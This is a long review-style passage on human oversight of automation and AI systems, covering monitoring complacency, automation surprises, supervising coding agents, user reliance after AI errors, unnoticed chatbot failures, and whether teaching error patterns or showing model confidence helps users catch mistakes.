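Operators evidently use both kinds of information. Neville Moray's keynote address, printed in Vincenzi (2004), *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, quotes work from 1974 by Crossman, Cooke and Beishon on how often process operators check an instrument. The frequency depended partly on whether operators could forecast the system's state from known patterns. They also checked more often whenever anything unusual seemed to be happening, even if they didn't know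 whether it involved that instrument.

Staying generally alert is hard work. Grier (2003) cites studies in which people rated long watching tasks as tedious but also as a substantial mental burden. Before those studies, psychologists blamed declining attention in such tasks on boredom and too little to do.

Monitoring also works poorly when a failure triggers no alert. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they detected fewer failures when the workload was high. A wrong answer from a language model is usually more like a miss than a false alarm, because it doesn't draw attention to itself.

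### Complacency or sensible sampling

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. People doing three tasks at once have to divide their attention. Someone who glances at the gauges every 20 seconds will miss a ten-second fault half the time, but looking more often might mean losing control of the aircraft. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that people looked less often than they should have. Moray and Inagaki also argued, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

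Bagheri and Jamieson tested this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* by calculating how often people should look at the gauges. They had earlier repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people while tracking their eye movements. The constant, high-reliability group again detected the fewest failures and looked at the gauges less often than any other group.

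But the constant, low-reliability group did about as well as the variable groups, unlike in the original experiment. This suggests that a steady error rate alone doesn't make people monitor badly, and that failures may also have to be rare. Rarity can't explain everything either, because in blocks with only two failures, people used to changing reliability still caught more of them than people used to constant high reliability. Both experiments had six people per group, which is too few to settle how steadiness and rarity combine.

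In the sampling model, the best strategy is to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the target every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The constant, high-reliability group fell well short of this strategy for the gauges, while the variable groups did not differ significantly from it. But everyone's strategy tended to improve over the two hours, including the constant, high-reliability group's. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, which should have grown as people got used to the automation. The groups' ratings of trust in the automation did not differ significantly, although a test this small could easily have missed a real difference.

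The best strategy was almost identical at both levels of reliability, even though people had seven failures to catch at one level and only two at the other. This is because the model uses the percentage of failures missed, so missing both of two failures is as bad as missing all seven. If each missed failure did the same damage, someone with two to catch would have less reason to watch the gauges than someone with seven, and the high-reliability group's behaviour would look more sensible.

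People's attitudes may also not be needed to explain their habits. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces the main findings with a simulated network that learns from experience. The simulation covers the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the recovery when people occasionally get the controls back.

 reproduces the main findings with a simulated network that learns from experience. The simulation covers the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the recovery when people get the controls back from time to time.

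### The price of having no cue

At the model's best rate, a person glances at the gauges about 140 times in ten minutes. With highly reliable software, those glances catch two failures, or one for every 70 glances. If the software failed only while one particular pump was running, and the pump ran for one minute in ten, someone who knew this could catch both failures with 14 glances.

A glance takes about a second, but checking a language model's answer can take minutes, so it makes sense to check less as the model improves. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches an error, and an uncaught error wastes half an hour. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking an answer saves an average of 1.5 minutes, so the user should check everything, and no errors get through. If the model improves until only 2% are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.6 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so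 the user should stop checking, and two errors in every hundred answers get through.

That user is better off, having traded 100 minutes of checking for an expected 60 minutes of damage, and is not being complacent. But if the same 2% of answers were wrong and all fell within a tenth of the answers that the user could identify in advance, ten minutes of checking would catch every error. Without a cue to where the errors are, people can decide only how much to check, and the errors they miss don't show that they were careless.

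### Automation surprises

Pilots also sometimes fail to understand their aircraft's automation. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings call it an *automation surprise* when the automatic systems do something the crew didn't expect, or fail to do something it did expect. The pilots can't say what the automation is doing, why, or what it will do next. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied pilots' experience with the flight management system (the computer that helps fly the planned route) and their understanding of how it works.

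Many surprises involve *modes*, settings that change what the automation does with the same input. Mica Endsley lists a possible example, the Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended. In such a case the automation works as designed, but the pilots are wrong about which mode it is in, so they have no reason to watch for a steep descent.

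Wording can have a similar effect on a language model, but an aircraft has a limited number of modes, so a manufacturer can list them and an instructor can rehearse the confusing ones. A crew that knows about the two kinds of descent can check which is active before entering a number, and designers can make the two harder to confuse.

Nobody can write such a list for the wording of chatbot requests. Just 20 features with two options each, such as whether a request says "please" or ends in a question mark, allow more than a million combinations. Most of them presumably make no difference, but users don't know which ones do. Trained pilots can lose track of even a few documented modes, so chatbot users are unlikely to keep track of undocumented ones. But a chatbot user usually has time to stop and check, unlike a crew close to the ground.

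### Supervising agents

Like the participants in the gauge experiments, people who use agents increasingly have other work to do while software handles most of the job. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced the result. One said that users of coding agents don't care about the commands along the way as long as they reach the end goal, and that even a long interaction could be mindless.

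Much of this is the sensible sampling that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. But a person can judge from the stakes only how serious an error would be, not how likely an output is to contain one.

An agent's early mistakes might be a sign that more will follow. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to read a file from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. It later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected code that contained it. A supervisor who noticed the first mistake could have checked the later claim more carefully. This helps only if early mistakes make later ones more likely and the supervisor is still reading the agent's log.

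Many deployed agents don't yet run for long without a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%, presumably because the first system's errors were harder to single out.

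It is hard to measure how well people catch rare errors over a long session because each person sees so few of them. If an agent makes one mistake in 100 outputs, a reviewer who reads 100 outputs in a day will see about one, and whether she catches it is little evidence of how reliable she is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer misses. It also suggests tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time, and using breaks, rotation and shifts to limit fatigue.

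Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, as the blocks with seven missed faults seem to have done for the variable group. But the planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If every planted error were a misspelled name or a wrong date, reviewers would learn to look for those, and their scores would rise even though they caught no more real errors.

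## Reliance after an error on an easy task: the diagram experiment

Anyone who uses a language model for long will probably see it fail at an easy task. They may then stop using it even for harder tasks that it does well, or they may keep using it as before and miss the next error. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI tool after seeing it make such errors.

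The tool drew diagrams from written descriptions. The simplest had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. First, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a prompt that another person had supposedly written, predicted whether the tool would succeed (earning 10 cents if they were right), and then saw the result. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, depending on the group, and the failed diagrams were either the simplest or the most complex.

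Participants then saw eight new sketches and bid for the chance to use the tool on each, with a prompt they would write themselves. They earned 50 cents for each successful diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and attempted the task. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. Someone who expects the tool to succeed 60% of the time, and cares only about average winnings, should bid 30 cents. Participants didn't see the results of their own prompts until the end, so they couldn't learn from them.

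| Errors in the ten demonstrations | Success rate shown | Average bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

Both drops in the bids are statistically significant, but it hardly mattered whether the tool's errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. The difference is about 1 cent before rounding and is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear gap and expected it to widen when the tool made several errors, but it did not widen.

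Bids changed little in response to errors of any kind. The success rate that participants saw fell by 40 points from the first group to the last, but the chance of success implied by their bids fell by only 12. Participants may have doubted their own prompts, or disliked the gamble or the work. Whatever the reason, bids that change so little with the number of errors are a poor way to detect whether it matters where the errors occur.

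### What a 1-cent difference can hide

The standard error of that difference is also about 1 cent, so the data are compatible with anything from a 1-cent effect in the opposite direction to a 3-cent effect. Two additional errors lowered bids by 2 or 3 cents, and the experiment could have missed an effect of that size from errors on easy tasks. The researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents. They also tested whether errors on easy diagrams were at least as bad as two more errors on hard ones, and one of two comparisons supported this. But they allowed a margin of 5 cents, so the test could give a positive result even if difficulty made no difference.

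The average bid also can't show whether people learned the pattern. A participant who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for simple sketches and a lot for complex ones, and someone who saw the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Because two of the eight sketches were easy, four were middling and two were hard, both people would have about the same average, as would someone who noticed no pattern. Separate bids for easy and hard sketches would better show whether users can foresee failures.

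Anthis and colleagues suspect that how easily people can learn an error pattern matters more than whether it looks human. They distinguish *alignment*, how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what users expect, from *clarity*, how certain users are about what the tool can do. In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams were poorly aligned but clear, because they all fell at the easy end of the difficulty scale and the demonstrations ran roughly in order of difficulty to help participants notice this. They propose a follow-up in which errors occur at random or depend on something people overlook, such as unusual characters in the labels, and they expect such errors to reduce use more than errors on easy tasks do. Failures caused by a harmless change of wording are similarly unclear, so the experiment doesn't test how people react to them.

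Some results suggest that errors on easy diagrams changed participants' opinions of AI. Participants rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity" before and after the tasks, and the ratings changed less favourably if the errors had been on easy diagrams (p = 0.036). After five such errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than those who did so at least weekly. The standard error of this difference is about 1 cent, as small as for the full sample, although only about a sixth of the participants saw five easy errors. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's eight bids as independent evidence, in which case the finding is less certain than it looks.

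### Earlier experiments that found a penalty

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported that errors on easy tasks undermined trust. They had people look for targets with the help of an automated aid. On difficult trials, people whose aid had made mistakes on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more than people whose aid had erred only on difficult ones. The first group also performed worse overall. An aid should be most useful on difficult trials, so the easy errors led people to reject help that they needed.

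Dreyfuss and Raux found a milder effect on beliefs about ChatGPT. About 800 people estimated its chance of solving a hard maths problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then estimated again. A failure lowered their estimate more if the failed problem was easy for people. The drop shrank by 0.076 points for each percentage point of difficulty (the share of people who got the problem wrong), so it was about 5 points larger after the easy failures in the experiment than after the hard ones. With a 50-cent reward, 5 points are worth about 2.6 cents. That is within the range the diagram experiment allows, so the two results don't contradict each other.

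If people assume that what is hard for them is hard for AI, there is even a reason to expect no difference in the diagram experiment. Everyone watched the tool attempt the same range of diagrams, so those who saw it fail on simple ones also saw it succeed on the most complex ones. Those successes could offset the failures. In Dreyfuss and Raux's data, a success raised estimates more the harder people found the problem, by 0.164 points for each point of difficulty, about twice the effect for failures. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of exam results, the successes and failures cancel exactly, because only the number of right answers matters for estimating the ability of candidates who sit the same exam.

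Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments with ChatGPT's maths answers and with the parenting chatbot Dewey had no such balance. In the maths experiment, participants updated their estimate after a single result. The parents who judged Dewey all saw the same three good answers, then two mistakes that were either fairly reasonable or strange, and no impressive success made up for the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen the strange mistakes used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15). With so few users, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The parents could also read free articles instead, so a small loss of trust could change their choice, whereas participants who gave up on the diagram tool lost the chance of a reward.

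In the first of the 2006 experiments, an aid that missed targets on easy trials missed none on difficult ones, so its successes could also have offset its failures. Feedback may explain why they didn't. People searching for a target can see when the aid has missed an obvious one, but when it reports a target they can't see, they may mistake its success for another error. In the diagram experiment, participants saw every result and then a summary, so the hard successes were as clear as the easy failures. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automation, likewise attributes the effect to errors standing out more on easy tasks.

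People may penalize an AI's error more when they have done the task themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognize an image before an automated aid gave its recommendation. The aid's failures lowered trust marginally more when the person's own answer had been right, and clearly more when the final outcome was bad. In the diagram experiment, participants watched demonstrations without drawing anything themselves, and a failure cost them at most a 10-cent bonus.

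In these respects, using a chatbot is more like searching for targets than like watching the demonstrations. Users recognize mistakes about things they know, but often can't tell when a hard answer is right. They may therefore lose more trust after an error on an easy task than the diagram bidders did, including trust in the AI on tasks it does well. Dreyfuss and Raux prove, in a theoretical model, that someone who judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. Such a person forms a single estimate of the AI's ability from everything they see. They use the AI for both kinds of task if the estimate is higher than human ability, and for neither if it is lower.

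### Blame that spreads to other systems

An error can also damage trust in systems that had no part in it. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reactions to errors by AI and by people in four experiments, each in a different context. Participants generalized from an AI system's error to other AI systems more broadly than from a comparable human error. Dai and colleagues attribute this to participants' belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. By contrast, Lee and See had described operators who lost trust in a faulty controller but not in similar, independent ones.

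Some of this spread is reasonable. Many products run on the same few models, so an error in one can be evidence about another. But two models may fail on different requests, and someone who gives up on both after one error has learned little about where either is weak and won't find out whether the second is better for that job.

### Who notices failures in real chats

Users wouldn't need to foresee failures if they reliably noticed and corrected them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for signs that users do so in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Language models labelled 63% of the conversations as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those cases, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, which Potts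 and Sudhof call an *invisible* failure. Another 12% of the failures were clearly visible, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

Users may have noticed some of the four in five failures that they gave no sign of noticing. Someone who sees a bad answer and switches to a search engine leaves no sign in the conversation. Most of the conversations had only one request and one reply, so the user had no later message in which to object. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%. The result is a good reason for developers not to rely on complaints, but it can't show how many errors people believed.

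Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. The original users never saw the new replies and couldn't react to them, so it was almost inevitable that most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The labels are uncertain too. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read conversations directly, they agreed on 86% of the failure labels. The researchers raised this to 94% by having three models first tag each conversation for signals, such as a frustrated user, and then giving the two annotators only a report of those tags. Some of the extra agreement comes from using the same report, and a wrong tag could lead both annotators to the same wrong label. Agreement between models also doesn't show that the user would have called the answer a failure.

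In a second analysis, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof asked whether skilled users do better. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade how skilfully the user worked with the AI in about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, on four levels from minimal to high. They set aside two large groups of unusual chats, one apparently produced by an automated service. In the rest, 64% of the conversations with the highest grade contained a failure, compared with 24% of those with the lowest. But only 22% of the failures in the high-grade conversations were invisible, compared with 86% in the low-grade ones.

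Those two percentages make skill look more protective against unnoticed errors than it is, because the skilled users had many more failures in total. Invisible failures occurred in about 14% of all high-grade conversations and 21% of all low-grade ones. The difference was larger for failures that the user visibly reacted to, at least in part, which occurred in about 50% of high-grade conversations and 3% of low-grade ones.

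Part of this contrast also comes from how the conversations were graded. Claude gave high grades to conversations in which users questioned answers and asked for changes, and failures become visible when users object. Because it graded conversations rather than people, a high grade doesn't measure a user's experience. The same person might argue with a model about a spreadsheet and accept its soup recipe without objecting.

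The claim that skilled users succeed more often depends on a statistical adjustment. Without it, 36% of the high-grade conversations had no failure label, compared with 76% of the low-grade ones. Potts and Sudhof explain this by the difficulty of the tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale for the most skilled users and 1.5 for the least skilled. After they adjusted for difficulty, the length of the conversation and the number of skilled behaviours, each step up in grade raised the odds of success by about 12%. Going from the lowest grade to the highest would turn a 50% chance of success into about 58%. These figures may understate skilled users' success, because a conversation can count as a failure even if the user catches an error and gets it corrected. But the adjustment also depends on the accuracy of the labels, and the same family of language models labelled the users' skill,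 the difficulty of the tasks and many of the failures.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a program that won't run exposes the mistake. The skilled users' habit of questioning answers and asking for changes requires time and enough knowledge to recognize a wrong answer, but they don't have to know in advance where a model will fail. In the Oxford trial, members of the public who worked through medical cases saw the models' suggestions but chose among them barely better than chance.

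## Two remedies: teaching users the error patterns and showing the model's confidence

Developers could teach users in advance where a model tends to fail, or warn them whenever the model's confidence in an answer is low.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching people a model's error patterns. Their software looked for groups of questions on which people and an AI model performed differently, a language model described each group, and people learned the descriptions. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this training made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. They then examined each step of the procedure to find out why.

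### Weak spots worth teaching

A pattern is worth teaching if it covers many of the model's errors and the model often fails on the questions that fit it. Stringham and colleagues measure these with *coverage*, the share of the model's errors that fall within a group of questions, and the *error ratio*, the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. Their cut-off is an error ratio of 0.5, at which a third of the answers are wrong. In the defect-inspection game, players gained by overriding the model on a whole category if the category's error ratio was above 0.25, so they would gain from learning any pattern that passes the cut-off.

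The researchers grouped questions by existing labels. MathCAMPS links each of its 4,900 school maths problems to one of 49 skills, such as solving linear equations with one unknown. Five skills passed the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and together contained 37.6% of its errors. Only one skill passed for GPT-4o, with 11.2% of its errors. Two of the health subjects in MMLU, the exam collection that Mozannar's group had used, passed for GPT-3.5 and contained 36.7% of its errors on the health questions. All five maths subjects passed too, so the lesson would be not to use GPT-3.5 for maths.

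Weak spots do exist, so a lack of them doesn't explain the disappointing result of 2023. But a user who had learned GPT-4o's one weak skill would still have no warning of eight out of nine errors. If the difference between these two models is typical, better models have fewer weak spots to teach. A lower cut-off would add patterns, but users who followed them would reject more correct answers.

Most real requests come without labels, so software has to find the patterns. Stringham and colleagues compared four methods for doing this. A language model scored how well each method's descriptions matched the known weak spots, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. Mozannar's method never scored above 3.25. For abstract algebra,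 the simple method identified field extensions and cyclic groups, while Mozannar's described complex mathematical problem-solving in general. Someone who learned the second description might distrust the model on most of mathematics. The scores also don't penalize false patterns, so even the simple method may produce some bad advice.

### Twenty people before and after a lesson

Stringham and colleagues also objected that the 2023 study measured success by the accuracy of person and model together. A person may correctly expect the model to get a question wrong and still not know the answer, so the lesson can work without raising that accuracy. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question.

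The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They judged 20 exam questions, studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of them did better the second time (p = 0.0009). The effect was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and by 11 points among those with it.

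The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions twice. More of it may come from the scoring. Five questions matched none of the taught patterns, and users had to recognize this to answer correctly. Nobody got these right before the lesson, when there were no patterns to compare them with, and 63% of the responses were right afterwards. If these were five of the 20 questions, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points, which is most or all of the improvement. The average score on the other 15 would then have barely changed.

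The results by subject fit that reading. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary maths, both of which the descriptions mentioned. But it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues suspect that people matched the moral scenarios to a description of sociology questions, which the model tends to get right. People can evidently learn a pattern when its description names the topic, but they also apply it where it doesn't belong, so learning about some weak spots can make them worse at recognizing other weak spots.

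Teaching users the error patterns helps with failures caused by rewording only if those failures follow something users can see. Wording is visible, and "write sums in symbols" would be an easy rule to teach. However, the labelled groups are topics and skills, and each mixes wordings that work with wordings that don't. Writing in capital letters is one of GPT-5's weaker kinds of instruction, yet the model broke about a fifth of these instructions, an error ratio of 0.24, which is less than half the cut-off. Lessons about phrasing would also need many entries. If a model's errors were spread evenly over 200 phrasings, each entry would cover 0.5% of the errors, and a user would have to memorize 100 entries to foresee half of them.

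### Knowing how a tool works

Another kind of lesson explains how an AI system works and leaves users to infer where it will fail. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested such a lesson with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing assistants. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions and how the program filters them. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the assistant. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

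The people who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. The researchers expected them to catch more mistakes, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

The evidence for this is rather weak. Only 42% of the better-informed group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and the count of errors in the finished letters includes mistakes that participants typed themselves. A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite, since 11% of the suggestions that the better-informed group accepted contained errors, compared with 22% for the others.

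Even if the groups had been perfectly matched, the longer video could not have helped anyone foresee the mistakes, because the software chose at random which suggestions to spoil. Knowing how a language model works gave no clue to where the mistakes would be, so people could catch them only by reading carefully. A course on how language models work doesn't replace information about where a particular model errs, though it may be worth taking for other reasons.

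### Software that predicts failures

People are poor at forecasting a model's errors unaided. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that people in a public challenge set up by the researcher Nicholas Carlini predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. This group, which includes several of the researchers who tested the 32 models, uses software to make the forecast instead.

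The group wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, when the demand is absent, to 5 and above. The levels rise steeply. At level 3, a group of about 1,000 people should almost certainly include someone who can meet the demand. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.

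GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and 15 models answered them. For each model, the researchers trained a predictor to learn from the ratings which combinations of demands lead to failure. The predictor also uses a 19th rating, for how hard the answer is to guess.

They also worked out each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Comparing these abilities with a question's demands can explain a forecast. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the demand of 4 on the second scale is well above its ability of 2.

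The table shows each predictor's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks successes above failures (guessing scores 0.5). The averages give more weight to more accurate models. The rival method is a language model the researchers trained to predict success from the question's text.

| Questions to predict | Rated demands, average | Rival method, average | Rated demands, for OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
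| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The predicted probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for a general audience, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the group's preprint, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, and results on familiar tasks are easier to predict, so it is safer to rely on the table.

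Suppose someone checks only the 20% of o1's answers that the predictor rates least likely to be correct. About 16% of all o1's answers were wrong. If the predictor's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, this check would find about 55% of the errors on new tasks and 42% on new benchmarks, compared with 20% for checking the same number of answers at random. The scores would save effort, but the check would still miss around half the errors.

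For exam-style questions, such software would probably predict a model's failures better than most users. A company could run it on every request and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model or to a person, so users wouldn't have to learn where the model fails. But the predictor has to be trained on each new model's results on thousands of questions, and it would need retraining after updates. The tests also used questions with definite answers, which leaves out much of what people ask chatbots to do.

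A predictor that looks only at what a question demands should be of little use for predicting the effect of rewording. "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" make the same demands, so a predictor that rates those demands accurately gives both the same chance of success. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues list prompt sensitivity, along with lucky guesses, among the sources of unpredictability that are "inherently irreducible". That seems too pessimistic, because the limit applies only to predictors that ignore wording. If a model fails on every sum that begins with "Add", a predictor that takes account of the word can learn this.

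### What people read into an explanation

A model's own confidence could warn users instead, but they rarely see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with that of 301 people, who read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally to the possible answers.

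The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained their answers in their usual style.

| Model | Questions | Model's confidence (AUC) | People's confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Google's PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exams | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that people's estimates were further from the actual success rates than the model's confidence was. On the exam questions, this was mainly because people trusted the answers too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than others did. The researchers chose questions spread evenly over the model's range of confidence, which probably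 makes its confidence look more useful than it would be on an ordinary mix. People's scores are still surprisingly low, given that they saw both the question and a full explanation.

In a second round of experiments, the models wrote explanations of different lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the opening phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence of about nine words giving the answer and the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may encourage long, convincing explanations because people like them.

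Each participant saw all the phrases, regardless of the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects confidence accurately, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. Both gaps were narrower in these ratings for all three models. The statistical evidence that the discrimination gap narrowed was strong for two models and moderate for PaLM 2. This simulation could underestimate the benefit, because its participants had no reason to treat "I am not sure" as informative, whereas regular users of a system with accurate wording could learn that it was.

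Honest wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across those experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. The lesson on failure patterns has the same limitation, because a warning improves the result only if the user can consult another source, such as a textbook, a colleague or a doctor. The participants had only their own knowledge.

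### Models' forecasts of their own success

Showing users a model's confidence helps only if that confidence predicts whether the model will succeed, and on programming work it's often a poor predictor. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

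Overconfidence by itself is fairly easy to correct. If a model is right 70% of the time when its confidence score is 90%, software can display 70% instead. Relabelling can't repair poor discrimination, where wrong answers often score higher than right ones, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment shows that a model can gain just by becoming more cautious. They offered each model nine tasks in a row, with $1 for success, a $1 penalty for failure, and the option to decline. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the offers and made a profit, although its forecasts became no better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it roughly broke even. All the models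 remained overconfident despite having a record of their own failures.

The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which an agent has to fix a problem in real software and may use its tools up to 70 times. Ten models gave a new forecast after every tool use. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

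The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their forecasts distinguished successes from failures best in the early steps. Later, the forecasts did this less well than at the start, though several of the models improved again when they assessed their finished work. A supervisor who uses such forecasts to decide when to step in should therefore give little weight to confidence that builds slowly during a long task.

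The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The Princeton tests of agents, which include models from 2026, found better calibration but no general gain in discrimination on GAIA.

### Whether the warning appears on the wording that fails

Confidence would protect users from harmful rewordings most directly if it were low for wordings that fail and high for wordings that work. Steyvers and Barkan did not vary the wording of a question, and a good overall AUC doesn't show that confidence differs in this way. Suppose half of all questions are robust, meaning the model answers them correctly in any wording, and the rest are fragile, meaning it fails on half of their wordings. A score of 100% for every robust question and 50% for every fragile one would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.83, about as good as the best figures in this section.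 But a fragile question would get the same score whether its wording worked or failed.

The closest evidence comes from two rewording studies, one by Dong and colleagues and the other by Razavi and colleagues. The models' own forecasts were poor predictors of which requests would fail, although neither study tested a leading model this way.

A direct test would take pairs of wordings of the same question where a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly, and count how often the model is less confident in its wrong answer.

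A score that failed this test could still be useful, because a user only needs to know which questions are fragile, not which wording will fail. In the example, someone who checked every answer marked 50% would catch all the errors by checking half of the answers. GPT-5's failures on word counts were more concentrated, all falling within 12% of requests. A score that picked out those requests would let a user catch every failure with 12 checks per 100 requests, even if it ignored wording. Confidence scores have a better chance than taught patterns of helping with this kind of error, because a fragile question may be detectable from the model's internal probabilities even when it has no feature that a person would notice.

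### Asking again or checking everything

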